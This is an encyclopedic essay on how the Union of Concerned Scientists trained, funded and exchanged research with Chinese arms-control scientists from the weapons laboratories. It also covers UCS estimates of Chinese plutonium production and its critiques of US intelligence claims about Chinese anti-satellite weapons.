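# The Union of Concerned Scientists and China's Arms-Control Scientists

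## The two communities and how they came into contact

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) is an American research and advocacy organisation that began in 1969 as a protest against the military use of science. Since the early 1990s its staff have worked with Chinese physicists and analysts who study nuclear arms control (limits on testing, building and using nuclear weapons). Many of these specialists work, or once worked, in the laboratories that design China's warheads. UCS helped train the younger ones, studied Chinese weapons and Chinese writing about them, and kept up unofficial talks in years when the two governments would not hold official ones.

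### UCS and its China staff

Scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) at the height of the Vietnam War. According to UCS's own history, Henry Kendall, Kurt Gottfried and others drafted a statement calling for research to turn away from military technology and towards environmental and social problems. Much of its work now concerns climate change and energy. It has nearly 250 staff and, according to its *We use science to make change happen*, is funded by donations from individuals and independent foundations and accepts no corporate or government grants.

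The UCS Global Security Program works on nuclear weapons, missile defence and the military uses of space, and aims to change American policy. Its scientists use published data to work out what a weapon can do, and colleagues then help them take the findings to members of Congress and reporters, as two former directors told TriplePundit. So the UCS physicists who met Chinese weapons scientists were open critics of US nuclear policy.

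Those two directors, the physicists David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, ran the China work from the start. Both had become interested in nuclear weapons as students. Gronlund joined a group of physicists in California who were teaching themselves about the threat, and Wright began reading about it in the library after seeing a documentary in 1981 about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. As young physicists at Cornell University, they circulated a pledge to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Two physicists in Illinois circulated a similar document, and together the two drew about 7,200 signatures, according to Physics Today's *Arms Control Experts Blend Idealism and Technical Know-How* (1999). When an arms-control post opened at UCS in autumn 1992, the couple applied for it together. UCS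 employed them for three-quarters of their time and MIT for the rest. By then they were already organising the Summer Symposium, a yearly meeting for young arms-control researchers. Gronlund left UCS in 2020, and both are now affiliated with a nuclear security laboratory at MIT, according to the author notes *Lisbeth Gronlund* at the Union of Concerned Scientists and *David Wright* at Scientific American.

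In 2002 UCS hired Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist who speaks fluent Mandarin. He has a doctorate in political theory, studied at Fudan University in Shanghai and had directed the China operations of an American educational exchange council. He was the China Project Manager for years. The UCS profile *Gregory Kulacki* now gives his title as East Asia Director, and his work also covers Japan and South Korea. The programme also has a China analyst, Robert Rust, who follows China's nuclear weapons programme and its politics, according to the UCS profile *Robert Rust*.

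### The Chinese weapons laboratories

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) runs China's nuclear weapons research, mostly from Mianyang in Sichuan province. Its Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM) in Beijing handles the theory, modelling and computer simulation of warheads. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited IAPCM in March 1994. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls his surprise at how well its scientists knew the outside world. Its director had studied in Berlin, the head of computational physics had spent a year at Yale, and others had recently attended a meeting of the American Physical Society.

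When these contacts took shape, both bodies answered to China's defence science commission, which oversaw the development of weapons of every kind. They had more or less chosen this arrangement. According to Hsu (1999), in *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, the laboratories first belonged to a new ministry whose interest was shifting to nuclear power, and they moved to the commission because they suspected the ministry of spending their budget elsewhere. Hsu, an analyst at the American Sandia laboratory who worked on exchanges with the Chinese, reads the move as a sign of the laboratories' influence.

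The move also left China's best-informed arms-control specialists on the military side of the nuclear establishment, with few ties to the civilian side. Some of them wanted to study a treaty to end the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons. Hsu found that they had little access to the production plants or the data, because a separate state corporation controlled both.

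IAPCM was the first of the laboratories to take up arms control. In April 1988 its deputy director, Hu Side, helped set up a four-day course on nuclear disarmament in Beijing, together with ISODARCO, an Italian school for disarmament research, and a Chinese state think tank. The participant list, ISODARCO (1988), names eight visitors and about 45 Chinese participants, nearly all of them from ministries, military academies, weapons institutes and state research bodies. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had worked on the American hydrogen bomb, and Frank von Hippel of Princeton both spoke on the first morning. Von Hippel is the earliest visible link between the two communities. He had encouraged Wright and Gronlund early in their careers, and a year after the Beijing course he and a Soviet colleague organised the Moscow gathering that the couple turned into the Summer Symposium.

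IAPCM pursued the new subject through the Program for Science and National Security Studies. The Nautilus Institute's *Li Bin* (2001), a biography of a physicist who later helped to run the programme, dates it to 1988 (Hsu gives 1989) and describes it as the first group of Chinese scientists to work on arms control. Its purpose was to promote research and build ties with other Chinese and foreign organisations. The field was still very small in January 1997, when IAPCM created a division for arms-control physics with a research staff of eight. With so few researchers, a year abroad for even a few people could change who did the work and how.

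Li (2011), in *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue*, compares the laboratories with the Second Artillery, the branch of the Chinese military that then ran its land-based missiles. Both kept grave secrets and faced foreign pressure to talk, but the scientists began joining international meetings in the late 1980s, about a decade before the officers, who at first attended as observers.

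Li explains the difference by experience. He says physicists were used to conferences and began with topics such as the consequences of nuclear war or the verification of arms cuts, where they could argue with graphs and formulas. They moved on to policy as they gained confidence. Li spent his early career at IAPCM, and his account flatters his former colleagues, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to secrecy or outside pressure.

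### Why weapons designers studied arms control

The bomb designers' skill at conferences does not explain why they wanted to discuss limits on the weapons they built. The central figure is Zhu Guangya, who earned a doctorate in nuclear physics at the University of Michigan in 1950 and became the chief organiser of China's bomb project later that decade. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) gives the fullest account of Zhu's part. It draws on American archives and on Chinese memoirs and biographies, since the Chinese archives are largely closed.

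Zhu was hostile to arms control when he first encountered it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground, and Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu to assess the agreement. In his assessment, titled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", Zhu argued that the superpowers had already done nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, whereas China had not yet tested at all. He advised China to master underground testing quickly.

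The subject came up again in 1986, when Deng Xiaoping, under international pressure, overruled the managers of the weapons programme and gave up atmospheric testing. Zhu and his colleagues concluded that diplomacy could upend their work with little warning and that they needed to anticipate it. They also reasoned that American warhead designs were close to the theoretical limit, so the United States would soon want a ban on all tests.

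This foresight also helped the weapons program. In 1986 and again in 1992, Zhu and others persuaded the government to speed up its underground tests before a ban arrived. China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996, hours before it announced a moratorium. The talks with American scientists cannot have prompted the 1986 effort, because they had not yet begun.

Hsu puts more weight on missile defence. Even an imperfect American system might stop the few missiles China could fire back after an attack. It might also set off an arms race that would divert China from economic growth. By the mid-1980s the Chinese leadership wanted a position on missile defence, and many institutions began studying arms control. Chinese weapons scientists and the two physicists who would run UCS's China work were worrying about the same American programme several years before UCS hired the couple.

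It is harder to say whether the weapons scientists came to believe in arms control. Wang thinks that Zhu did, and cites a 1991 speech in which Zhu argued that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons and that every nuclear power should pledge no first use. No first use is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China has made that promise since its first nuclear test in 1964. The United States has declined to match it, and Kulacki, in *Chickens Talking With Ducks* (2011), describes how American analysts tend to discount China's pledge, partly because they remember the Soviet one.

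When a senior Chinese official recommended no first use to Americans, he was repeating his government's position, so the speech is weak evidence that his views had changed. It seems safer to accept Hsu's judgement that people in China who studied arms control did not necessarily advocate it, and that the research was mainly meant to ensure China knew what it was getting into before it negotiated. Some individuals may well have supported arms control themselves.

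### Official and unofficial channels

Diplomats classify these contacts by who takes part. Track I refers to talks between governments, and track II to talks among people outside government. In track 1.5, officials and serving officers join the outside experts but attend in a private capacity. One track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons began in 2004. An agency of the US Defense Department funded nearly all of it, according to Pacific Forum (2024), the think tank that ran the dialogue for most of its existence. UCS, which has a rule against taking government grants, belongs on track II.

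The scheme fits China poorly, because in the late 1980s almost everyone there who understood nuclear weapons worked for the state. Wolfgang Panofsky, the retired director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, encountered this problem immediately. He chaired a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that had held private talks on arms control with Soviet scientists through the 1980s. He also advised the Chinese government on a particle collider in Beijing, and he used that position to propose similar talks in China.

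On 23 May 1988, a few weeks after the ISODARCO course, about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts came to hear Panofsky speak. They included Hu Side and Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine freely. The Chinese speakers explained their government's policy, and Wang notes that none of them directly questioned any part of it. One asked whether scientists who took state money for such meetings could count as independent. Panofsky replied that he knew the two sides differed, but that informal talks were still worth having if each side could brief its government afterwards.

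Zhu Guangya was on the list that day but did not appear. The physicist T. D. Lee, a Nobel laureate who had gone to America in the same group of students as Zhu in 1946, arranged a lunch for the next day, where Zhu promised to do his best. A two-day formal session followed in October, with a Chinese team of six. Zhu again did not attend, but Hu Side recalled years later that the team reported to Zhu every night and that Zhu suggested what to ask and what opinions to express. Zhu himself had needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. In 1991 the Chinese side became a standing body, the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, chaired by Zhu and made up entirely of state employees.

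An American at that table was therefore hearing indirectly from the management of the weapons programme. This limited candour, but it made what people did say more informative. In May one Chinese participant remarked that China would prefer a quota of tests for each nuclear power to a complete ban. Panofsky told the ambassador and staff at the US embassy, who had never heard of the idea. In October Hu Side gave a weapons designer's reason for seeing little use in a ban on tests above ten kilotons. The main difficulty in a hydrogen bomb is the primary, the first stage that sets off the rest, and it usually yields less than ten kilotons.

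The American side was not wholly private either. State Department officials briefed Panofsky's delegation before it left, and his committee kept the government informed of its meetings. But its members could and did contradict Washington in front of foreigners.

This was the senior channel, and the Americans in it included former laboratory directors and presidential advisers. The committee required participants to keep the talks confidential and, as a practice, issued no communiqués, joint statements or public reports. Direct cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, which ran from 1995 to 1999, grew partly out of this channel. UCS worked at a more junior level and more openly. Its staff dealt largely with younger people, offered them training, and published their own findings.

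The recruits came from the same institutes. Li lists UCS among the places where the Chinese nuclear establishment sent its young scientists to learn arms control, alongside Princeton, MIT, Stanford, the University of Maryland and the Sandia laboratory. Their junior rank may have made this easier. Zhu, who held high office in the defence science commission, declined to seek money from foreign foundations for arms-control research in China. Li recalls that the nuclear institutions did apply to such foundations for money to hold meetings and train students. Li himself went to MIT in 1994 on an American fellowship.

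## Training young Chinese scientists

UCS trained young scientists mainly at the Summer Symposium, which began because Frank von Hippel and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev worried in the late 1980s that too few young Soviet scientists understood arms control. In September 1989 students and faculty at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, an elite school that supplied physicists to the Soviet weapons programme, organised a meeting to interest more of them in the subject. Most participants were Soviet or American, with smaller delegations from Britain and China, according to UCS's *International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs* (2014).

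*Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2020), a memoir in the form of interviews, dates this first meeting to 1991. That is almost certainly a mistake, since UCS and Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security both date it to 1989. Von Hippel was probably thinking of the third meeting, which the same Moscow institute hosted in 1991.

At the first meeting, senior people lectured and the young mostly listened. The rule that every participant presents his or her own research began at the second meeting, at Princeton in August 1990, and the organisers kept it from then on. This was demanding for a young weapons scientist from a secret institute, who had to find a question he or she could answer from open sources and then defend the answer in front of foreigners.

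Formal papers could also be a way of avoiding discussion. Before Panofsky's first formal session with the Chinese scientists in October 1988, the American ambassador warned him that presentations might fill the whole time. According to Wang, Panofsky wrote afterwards that his main problem had been to keep a discussion going. The symposium left more time for discussion. Forden (2009), in *UCS Summer Symposium 2009*, described a day in Shanghai with four talks by young scientists and plenty of time to argue about them. One talk, on the presence or absence of radioactive xenon after North Korea's nuclear tests, made Forden, an MIT weapons analyst, reconsider whether the 2009 test had been nuclear at all. Two others proposed deterring terrorists by tracing nuclear or microbial material to its source. Forden thought these two talks were very good, but they did not convince him.

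Participants also learned how to make a living in the field. Wright told Physics Today in 1999 that learning the work was "almost an apprenticeship", in which newcomers had to see how people think about the problems and how to approach the foundations that fund the research.

### The meetings in China

Small Chinese delegations attended each of the first three symposiums, and in August 1991 the Chinese participants offered to host the next one. The Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai hosted it in 1992.

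Fudan already had ties to Princeton. Its president, the MIT-educated physicist Xie Xide, had told von Hippel about Shen Dingli, a doctoral student interested in international relations. Shen went to Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher and later led the Fudan center. In 1991 Shen and Xie's successor, Yang Fujia, invited von Hippel to lecture on arms control at Fudan.

Beginning with the Shanghai meeting, UCS took on a primary role in organising the symposium and raising money for it. *International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs* (Loranger 2004) credits UCS with every meeting since 1989, but UCS claims less in its own account, which is more accurate and agrees with Princeton's. The mistake is easy to make because Wright and Gronlund were already organising the symposium when UCS hired them.

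The symposium returned to Fudan in 1999 and 2009. Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics hosted it in 1996, and Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, hosted it in 2004. It met in Hong Kong in 2017. All the mainland hosts were universities, and UCS never held the symposium at a weapons laboratory.

The 1996 meeting may have mattered most inside China, where it gave researchers whom the system kept apart a reason to talk to one another. UCS planned it to widen contacts between foreign specialists and the growing number of Chinese researchers. UCS says most of those researchers did not know that others in China were working on similar issues, and that the meeting helped them form a community. This is UCS's account of its own event, but Li noticed something similar in the track 1.5 dialogues that began in the late 1990s. Before each dialogue, the Second Artillery and other Chinese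 organisations held preparatory meetings, where they learned each other's positions and argued frankly.

Over three decades the symposium brought together more than 500 people from over 40 countries, but neither UCS nor Princeton says how many were Chinese. The mix of nationalities changed as the meeting grew. More than 60 researchers came to MIT in 1993. The arms-control half still consisted mostly of Americans, Russians and Chinese, but the organisers had added people from India, Pakistan, Ukraine, Japan and Germany. Loranger counted eleven nations at the Moscow meeting ten years later.

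UCS led the symposium until 2019, when Wright and Gronlund were preparing to leave the organisation. Princeton then took it over and relaunched it in 2020 as the Princeton School on Science and Global Security. The School's October 2025 meeting had sixteen early-career participants from eight countries.

### Li Bin's career

A physicist could become interested in arms control after a week or so of talks but needed longer to change fields. Wright (2012), in *24th International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs*, counted more than two dozen scientists from Russia, China, India, Pakistan, South Korea and Iran who had held research fellowships at UCS or elsewhere, for example at Princeton, Maryland, Harvard or MIT. Wright did not name them or say how many had worked at UCS. Li, who lists UCS among the places that trained young Chinese scientists, names nobody either, so the number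 of Chinese fellows at UCS could have been very small.

Li's career is an example of such training, although UCS had at most a small part in it. He earned two physics degrees at Peking University and entered CAEP's graduate school in 1990 to study arms control. He researched limits on laser weapons for missile defence there, and he also worked part-time for the defence science commission. His supervisor was Du Xiangwan, a deputy director of IAPCM who had helped to start its arms-control research.

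After finishing his doctorate in 1993, Li joined IAPCM and began working on the proposed ban on nuclear tests. He belonged to a technical group that supported China's negotiators in Geneva. A year later he won a two-year fellowship from two American organizations, the Social Science Research Council and the MacArthur Foundation. According to the Nautilus Institute, he spent the first year at MIT, training in international relations, and the second at Princeton, working on the test ban, missile defence and the spread of missiles.

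The same fellowship scheme had paid for Wright and Gronlund's move from physics into arms control a few years earlier. Li spent his year at MIT in the programme where the couple worked part-time, so he very probably knew them. But his published biographies list no position at UCS, and it would be wrong to call him a UCS trainee.

Li returned to IAPCM in the summer of 1996, within two years of leaving for America. Almost immediately, he went to Geneva as a technical adviser to his government for the last round of talks on the test-ban treaty, which he had studied in America. He then set up and directed the institute's new arms-control division.

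Li left IAPCM in 1999. Hu Side and Du, who had built up the subject there, had by then moved on, according to von Hippel and Kurokawa. Li founded a small research institute at a college in Beijing with money from the Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation. In 2001 he moved to Tsinghua University to direct its Arms Control Program.

Du's other star student, Zhang Hui, did not return to IAPCM. He went to Princeton in 1997 and in September 1999 joined Harvard's Kennedy School, where he studies China's nuclear policy and fissile material, according to the Belfer Center's *Hui Zhang*. Von Hippel calls him the leading expert in the United States on China's nuclear fuel cycle. American researchers gained a great deal from his move.

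### Li's argument about expertise

In 2011 Li drew on this history to argue that the Second Artillery was reluctant to hold the more frequent high-level talks American officials wanted because it had less expertise in international dialogue than the weapons laboratories. Americans commonly attributed its reluctance to fear of pressure to reveal more and more. But the laboratories talked readily under the same secrecy and pressure, so Li thought the difference in expertise was the only reasonable explanation left.

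He supported this with the Second Artillery's record. Its first observers at the track 1.5 dialogues were mostly officials in charge of foreign affairs. Next it sent professors who taught strategy at its colleges, and later it let them move from the back row to the table and join in. Some began to publish, and one wrote in 2007 that excessive secrecy showed a lack of self-confidence. Li recommended hosting young officers as visiting scholars, as American institutions had hosted laboratory scientists in the 1990s, and no longer pushing China to go faster than it was ready to.

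The record over time is better evidence than the comparison because it follows a single institution whose need for secrecy presumably changed little. Even so, it is not clear that expertise came first. The Second Artillery sent its observers before they knew much about such meetings, and the laboratories had done the same. Hu Side and a few colleagues attended an ISODARCO course in Italy in 1986. Von Hippel, who lectured there, suspects that they mostly sat and listened, since Hu's English was limited. In both cases the people sent were not yet experts, so expertise can explain why they later spoke up but not why they first went.

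The laboratories had a motive of their own because they expected a test ban, which would stop their designers' experiments. A ban would have much less effect on officers responsible for keeping existing missiles ready. The two institutions therefore differed in motive as well as expertise, and a comparison of only two cases cannot separate the effects of these differences.

Li also reports an episode that does not fit his argument well. The lab-to-lab programme collapsed in 1999 after a US congressional committee accused Chinese nuclear scientists of spying. The Chinese laboratories then refused, for political reasons, to resume it until the US government formally acknowledged that the earlier cooperation had been useful. They had plenty of experts by then, and these experts were still willing to meet American laboratory scientists at other gatherings.

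Li went through the kind of training he recommends, so he knows first-hand how the laboratories changed, but he may also overrate the training. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that outside events got the laboratories interested and that training made it easier for them to keep talking and to move from physics to policy.

### Who paid

At first, IAPCM had no budget for international meetings. At the end of the 1988 course in Beijing, Hu Side and Du told von Hippel they wanted to hold one every two years, with many more foreigners. Von Hippel drafted a proposal to the MacArthur Foundation, which supported the resulting Beijing Seminars on International Security for about twenty years. The hosts provided rooms and meals, and the participants paid for their own travel. The seminars grew to perhaps 100 foreigners and twice as many Chinese, far more than attended the symposium. They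 were IAPCM's meetings, not UCS's, although many people took part in both.

The foundation grants were small. *Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics*, the MacArthur Foundation's list of its grants to IAPCM, shows eleven awards between 1988 and 2005, totaling $730,400. In *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today*, Kulacki (2014) named Ford, Carnegie and Ploughshares as funders alongside MacArthur, and argued that their modest spending in the 1990s had a lasting effect. He wrote that as the scientists who benefited rose through the laboratories, they built on this start with the laboratories' own funds. He had just come from a conference in Hangzhou, where he saw many young, technically trained Chinese specialists.

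Kulacki gave no Chinese budget figures, and he worked for an organisation that had helped with the training. The MacArthur list suggests that the handover came later than his account implies. More than half of the money arrived in 2000 or later, including $200,000 in 2005 for a further three years. The laboratories may have been adding their own money by then, but they were still taking foreign grants. The claim is easier to believe for 2014, though Kulacki himself noted that the laboratories' commitment was limited, since most of their technical work on arms control was still part-time.

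The American side never had government funding to rely on. In 2012 a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for the symposium. The MacArthur Foundation later decided to stop funding nuclear arms control work, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, lost $335,000 a year as a result.

Foundation money also helped the study of arms control spread from the laboratories into universities. In 2005 Tsinghua's Arms Control Program received $250,000 over three years for courses, public lectures, exchanges and seminars that were open to government officials as well as students, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Awards More Than $1 Million to Expand Pool* (2005). By 2014, Kulacki wrote, most of China's leading international relations programmes offered courses in arms control. He partly credited former symposium participants who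 had taken the subject beyond the laboratories.

UCS says that past symposiums led to China's first university-based programme in security and arms control, but does not name it. Von Hippel calls Li's programme at Tsinghua China's first in arms control, but that cannot be quite right. According to the Nautilus Institute, Li's small institute was already working closely with a Nuclear Policy Studies Program at Peking University in June 2000, before he moved to Tsinghua. The universities probably drew on several sources of training, including the symposium.

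Their growth did open other ways into the field. Wu Riqiang spent six years as a missile engineer before earning a doctorate in political science at Tsinghua in 2012. He held fellowships at four American universities and is now a professor at Tsinghua, according to *WU Riqiang*, a profile by APLN, an Asia-Pacific nuclear policy network. Tong Zhao attended the 2014 symposium at Princeton as a doctoral student in international affairs, according to Georgia Tech's *Nunn School PhD Students Participate in International Symposium* (2014). He later wrote with Li about reducing nuclear risks.

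## Technical analysis and the reading of Chinese sources

UCS's research on China relied more on Chinese documents than on Chinese colleagues. The main joint publication was an early article, *China and a fissile material production cut-off* (1995), which Gronlund, Wright and Liu Yong wrote for the journal *Survival*. Liu also translated parts of an official Chinese history of the nuclear industry for Gronlund and Wright. Liu's affiliation at the time is unclear, so the article is not evidence that UCS published jointly with a weapons laboratory.

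In 1993 the UN General Assembly called, without opposition, for a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. In May 1995 China and the other four recognised nuclear powers committed themselves to concluding negotiations early. Gronlund, Wright and Liu examined China's policy on joining the treaty, including its security worries, its weapons programme and the problem of verification. China's position depended heavily on how much material it already had, because a country with a large stock can give up production more easily. China had never published a figure for its stock.

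### How much plutonium China made

Wright and Gronlund (2003), in *Estimating China's Production of Plutonium for Weapons*, calculated that China had made between 2 and 5 tonnes of plutonium at two sites before it stopped around 1990. They had no Chinese co-author, but they consulted Zhang Hui, who was by then at Harvard. Zhang clarified when the reactors had closed and apparently worked out how much heat the cooling towers at one site could remove. Most of the history came from the official book that Liu had helped to translate, published in Beijing in 1987, and from the work of John Lewis and Xue Litai, historians of the Chinese bomb.

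A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs, so its output depends on how much heat it produces. Wright and Gronlund used a simple formula for one year's production:

*plutonium (kg) = P × C × β × 365*

Here P is the reactor's thermal power in megawatts. C is the capacity factor, meaning the energy the reactor produced divided by what it would have produced at full power all year. β is the plutonium made per megawatt-day, which is 0.00085 kilograms for ordinary weapon-grade material.

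According to the official history, the older reactor, at Jiuquan in Gansu province, ran for 244 days in its best year, which makes C about 0.67. Its power was harder to establish, and Wright and Gronlund inferred it from several kinds of evidence. The first American production reactors had started at 250 megawatts and the first Soviet ones at 300, and engineers later raised their power to several times those levels. Photographs of Jiuquan showed six cooling towers, each able to remove perhaps 100 to 200 megawatts. Operators normally keep about a third of their towers in reserve, so the reactor probably ran at no more than 400 to 800 megawatts. The capacity of the small plant that first extracted plutonium from the spent fuel suggested a limit of about 280 megawatts in the early years.

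They assumed that the reactor's power rose to 250 megawatts by 1975 and to 500 by the end of 1982. After allowing for frequent early breakdowns and two long shutdowns, they estimated that it had produced 0.75 tonnes of plutonium by the time production ended in 1984, with a range of 0.5 to 1.5 tonnes.

China built the other reactor at Guangyuan in Sichuan, one of several remote sites chosen to be harder to attack. Much less was known about it. Wright and Gronlund assumed that it was moderately larger than the Jiuquan reactor, started in 1975 and reached 1,000 megawatts after eight years. It then ran at that level for seven more, with a capacity factor of 0.7. Each of those years would have produced:

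*1,000 × 0.7 × 0.00085 × 365 ≈ 217 kg*

Seven such years make 1.5 tonnes, nearly half of their central estimate for both sites together. The 1.5-tonne figure depends on a reactor power for which they had almost no direct evidence. They were open about this, giving Guangyuan a range of 1.5 to 3.5 tonnes, testing how each assumption affected the result, and inviting others to repeat the calculation with better data.

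The total mattered because it limited how many warheads China could build without restarting production. Wright and Gronlund cited an outside estimate that China's existing weapons contained 1 to 2 tonnes. American intelligence expected China to increase the warheads on its long-range missiles from about 20 to between 75 and 100, which would take another 0.2 to 0.4 tonnes. A force of 200 would take 0.6 to 0.9 tonnes. China could manage either easily if it had made 5 tonnes, but with only 2 it might have very little to spare, and a cut-off treaty would make that shortage permanent. In that case, China could reasonably hesitate to sign while the United States was planning missile defences, even though it had told foreigners that it no longer produced the material.

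Later researchers did not narrow the range much. Zhang (2011), in *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks*, used new information about the Guangyuan reactor, including a satellite photograph, to estimate total plutonium production at 2 tonnes, give or take half a tonne. Wright (2011), in *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production*, reported this lower figure without disputing it and noted that the US Department of Energy had estimated a stockpile of 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes in 1999. He calculated that Zhang's figure would allow about 450 warheads, after subtracting the plutonium China had used in tests and assuming 4 kilograms per weapon.

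Zhang later raised the estimate to 3.45 tonnes. Swegle and Yeaw then reworked it in *China's Historical Plutonium Production* (2021) and got 5.2 tonnes. They used mostly the same information but disagreed with Zhang about how far production slowed after 1979 and when the Guangyuan reactor stopped making plutonium for weapons. Zhang had by then adopted a power of 600 megawatts for the Jiuquan reactor from a 1990 Chinese publication, well above what Wright and Gronlund had assumed for most of the reactor's life.

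A 2013 estimate by Esin and Anichkina was much larger than Zhang's. They relied heavily on Russian scientists who said they had helped China develop its nuclear complex, and they assumed that the reactor at Guangyuan was far more powerful and made weapons plutonium for longer. Swegle and Yeaw found some of their numbers problematic. The total was still in dispute after almost two decades of further work, mostly because of Guangyuan, the site Wright and Gronlund had known least about. Wright and Gronlund probably had some of the inputs wrong, but they were right to stress how rough their estimate was.

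### The parasite satellite

After UCS hired Kulacki in 2002, it could also check the Chinese sources behind American government claims. Chinese scientists did not co-author this work, in which UCS mainly questioned the quality of American intelligence.

In its 2003 and 2004 reports to Congress on Chinese military power, the Pentagon repeated a claim that China had developed a "parasitic microsatellite", a small craft that would attach itself to a larger satellite and disable it on command. The only source was a Hong Kong newspaper article of January 2001. The Pentagon conceded in 2003 that it could not confirm the story. In 2004 it conceded that it was still evaluating the story, but added that China would soon test the device in space.

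*A Military Intelligence Failure?* (Kulacki and Wright, 2004) reports finding more than 70 versions of the story on the Chinese internet. Hong Chaofei, a self-described "military enthusiast" in a small town in Anhui province, wrote the earliest in October 2000. He ran a bulletin board about secret weapons that China would use against Americans in a war over Taiwan. Another of these weapons was a "scaring bow", which would make enemy pilots think that a weapon had locked on to them. The Hong Kong paper had tidied up Hong's prose but kept his order of points and copied several passages character for character.

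Hong seems to have started from real Chinese research. Engineers at Tsinghua University had described two small imaging satellites at a conference in Utah in 1999. Hong's account described a weapon that closely resembled them and added a short paragraph on how it would grip its target. One of the Tsinghua satellites was launched on the same rocket as a British satellite that could manoeuvre close to other spacecraft. Some reporters credited the Chinese satellite with the British one's abilities, which gave American readers another reason to believe Hong's story.

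UCS's contacts in China helped a little with this research. In April 2004 UCS held a symposium on space in Beijing with two Chinese universities, where Joan Johnson-Freese of the US Naval War College discussed how Americans had confused the Tsinghua satellite with the supposed weapon. Kulacki and Wright cited her remark in their paper four months later. The rest of the research needed only a good reader of Chinese and a search engine, so the Pentagon had less excuse for not doing it.

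The Pentagon dropped the parasite satellite from its 2005 report. UCS's paper may have been the reason, but the only evidence is the timing. The Pentagon continued to tell Congress that China planned to field anti-satellite weapons, but no longer gave a source.

### A mistranslated sentence

In *New Questions About U.S. Intelligence on China*, Kulacki and Wright (2005) looked for the basis of that claim and found a possible source in a March 2005 report by the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, a US Air Force body. The report includes a boxed quotation attributed to an instructor at the Langfang Army Missile Academy. In the report's translation, China "will" follow foreign satellite technology and the military use of space "while actively developing" anti-satellite systems.

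Kulacki and Wright traced this to the last sentence of an article by Zhang Liying, a junior instructor, and two colleagues. The Chinese verb means "should", so the instructors were recommending a policy, but the Air Force translator turned the sentence into a statement of what China was doing. The translator also rendered *junbei kongzhi*, the ordinary Chinese term for arms control, as "military use of space". The instructors had written that China should watch the progress of arms control in space so that it could decide in time how to respond, but the Air Force version left out the part about deciding.

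The academy mainly trained young artillery officers and closed in July 2004. Kulacki and Wright found no other article on anti-satellite weapons by anyone who worked there. Even as corrected, though, the sentence shows that the instructors wanted China to actively develop these weapons as insurance in case diplomacy failed.

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites in a test. The Pentagon had therefore been right that China was working on anti-satellite weapons, although it had offered poor public evidence. This does not refute Kulacki and Wright, who had said in both papers that they took no position on whether such a programme existed. But anyone reassured by their findings would have been misled, because the worthlessness of a source is very little evidence that the weapon does not exist.

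Kulacki complained more broadly that American analysts read too few Chinese sources and did not ask who had written them. His *Lost in Translation* (2006) gives the example of a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, which warned in 2001 of a "space Pearl Harbor". The commission's quotation about attacking American satellites looked like an official Chinese statement but came from a magazine essay by a junior officer, Wang Hucheng. Wang had taken his list of American weaknesses from American documents, so US planners were in effect reading their own worries.

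Kulacki made a small mistake of his own in the same article. He wrote that two Hong Kong newspapers had carried the satellite story, but he named the same paper twice, with different spellings. His endnotes show that the other paper was *Ming Pao*.

*Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Technology in Chinese Open-Source Publications* (Kulacki, 2009) draws on a larger sample of 1,486 articles from 1971 to 2007 that used the term "anti-satellite", which Kulacki found by searching a Chinese digital library. A study for a US congressional commission had used 20 articles and three books. Kulacki classed 49% of the articles as reviews (mostly of foreign publications), 29% as analysis, 16% as polemic and only 6% as technical studies. An article picked at random was therefore more likely to summarize foreign writing than to be a Chinese engineer's account of Chinese work. Kulacki's survey is a guide to the literature,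 and he did not try to use it to establish China's policy.

### Words with two meanings

Careful translators could still disagree, because Chinese institutions used some terms differently. Li and Kulacki discussed this problem at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in *Making the U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Dialogue Effective* (2011). By then American and Chinese specialists had compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in both languages. They did this through the US National Academy of Sciences committee and the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, the senior channel that Panofsky and Zhu had set up, rather than through UCS.

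The compilers could not agree on several important entries, including the difference between "minimal" and "limited" deterrence. In Western usage, minimal deterrence usually means just enough weapons to hit back at a few cities. Limited deterrence means a larger force that could also strike military targets and fight a nuclear war at several levels. An American who hears a Chinese speaker use one term to mean the other could badly misjudge how many missiles China wants.

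The Second Artillery had not worked on the glossary with the laboratories and, according to Li, did not fully accept it. Li's best example is *weishe*. The weapons scientists, who took their vocabulary from Western books and UN documents, use it to mean deterrence, a threat meant to stop an attack. The military uses it to mean coercion, which can include threats meant to make an opponent give something up. An American could therefore hear a physicist describe China's nuclear *weishe* at a meeting, find the same word in a military textbook, and reasonably suspect that the physicist had been hiding something.

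Li argued that the officers lacked experience in dialogue, and he suggested that the Pentagon and the Chinese military write a glossary of their own. This was a modest and sensible proposal. A glossary would not have settled their disagreements about policy, but it would have shown the two militaries which disagreements were only about words.

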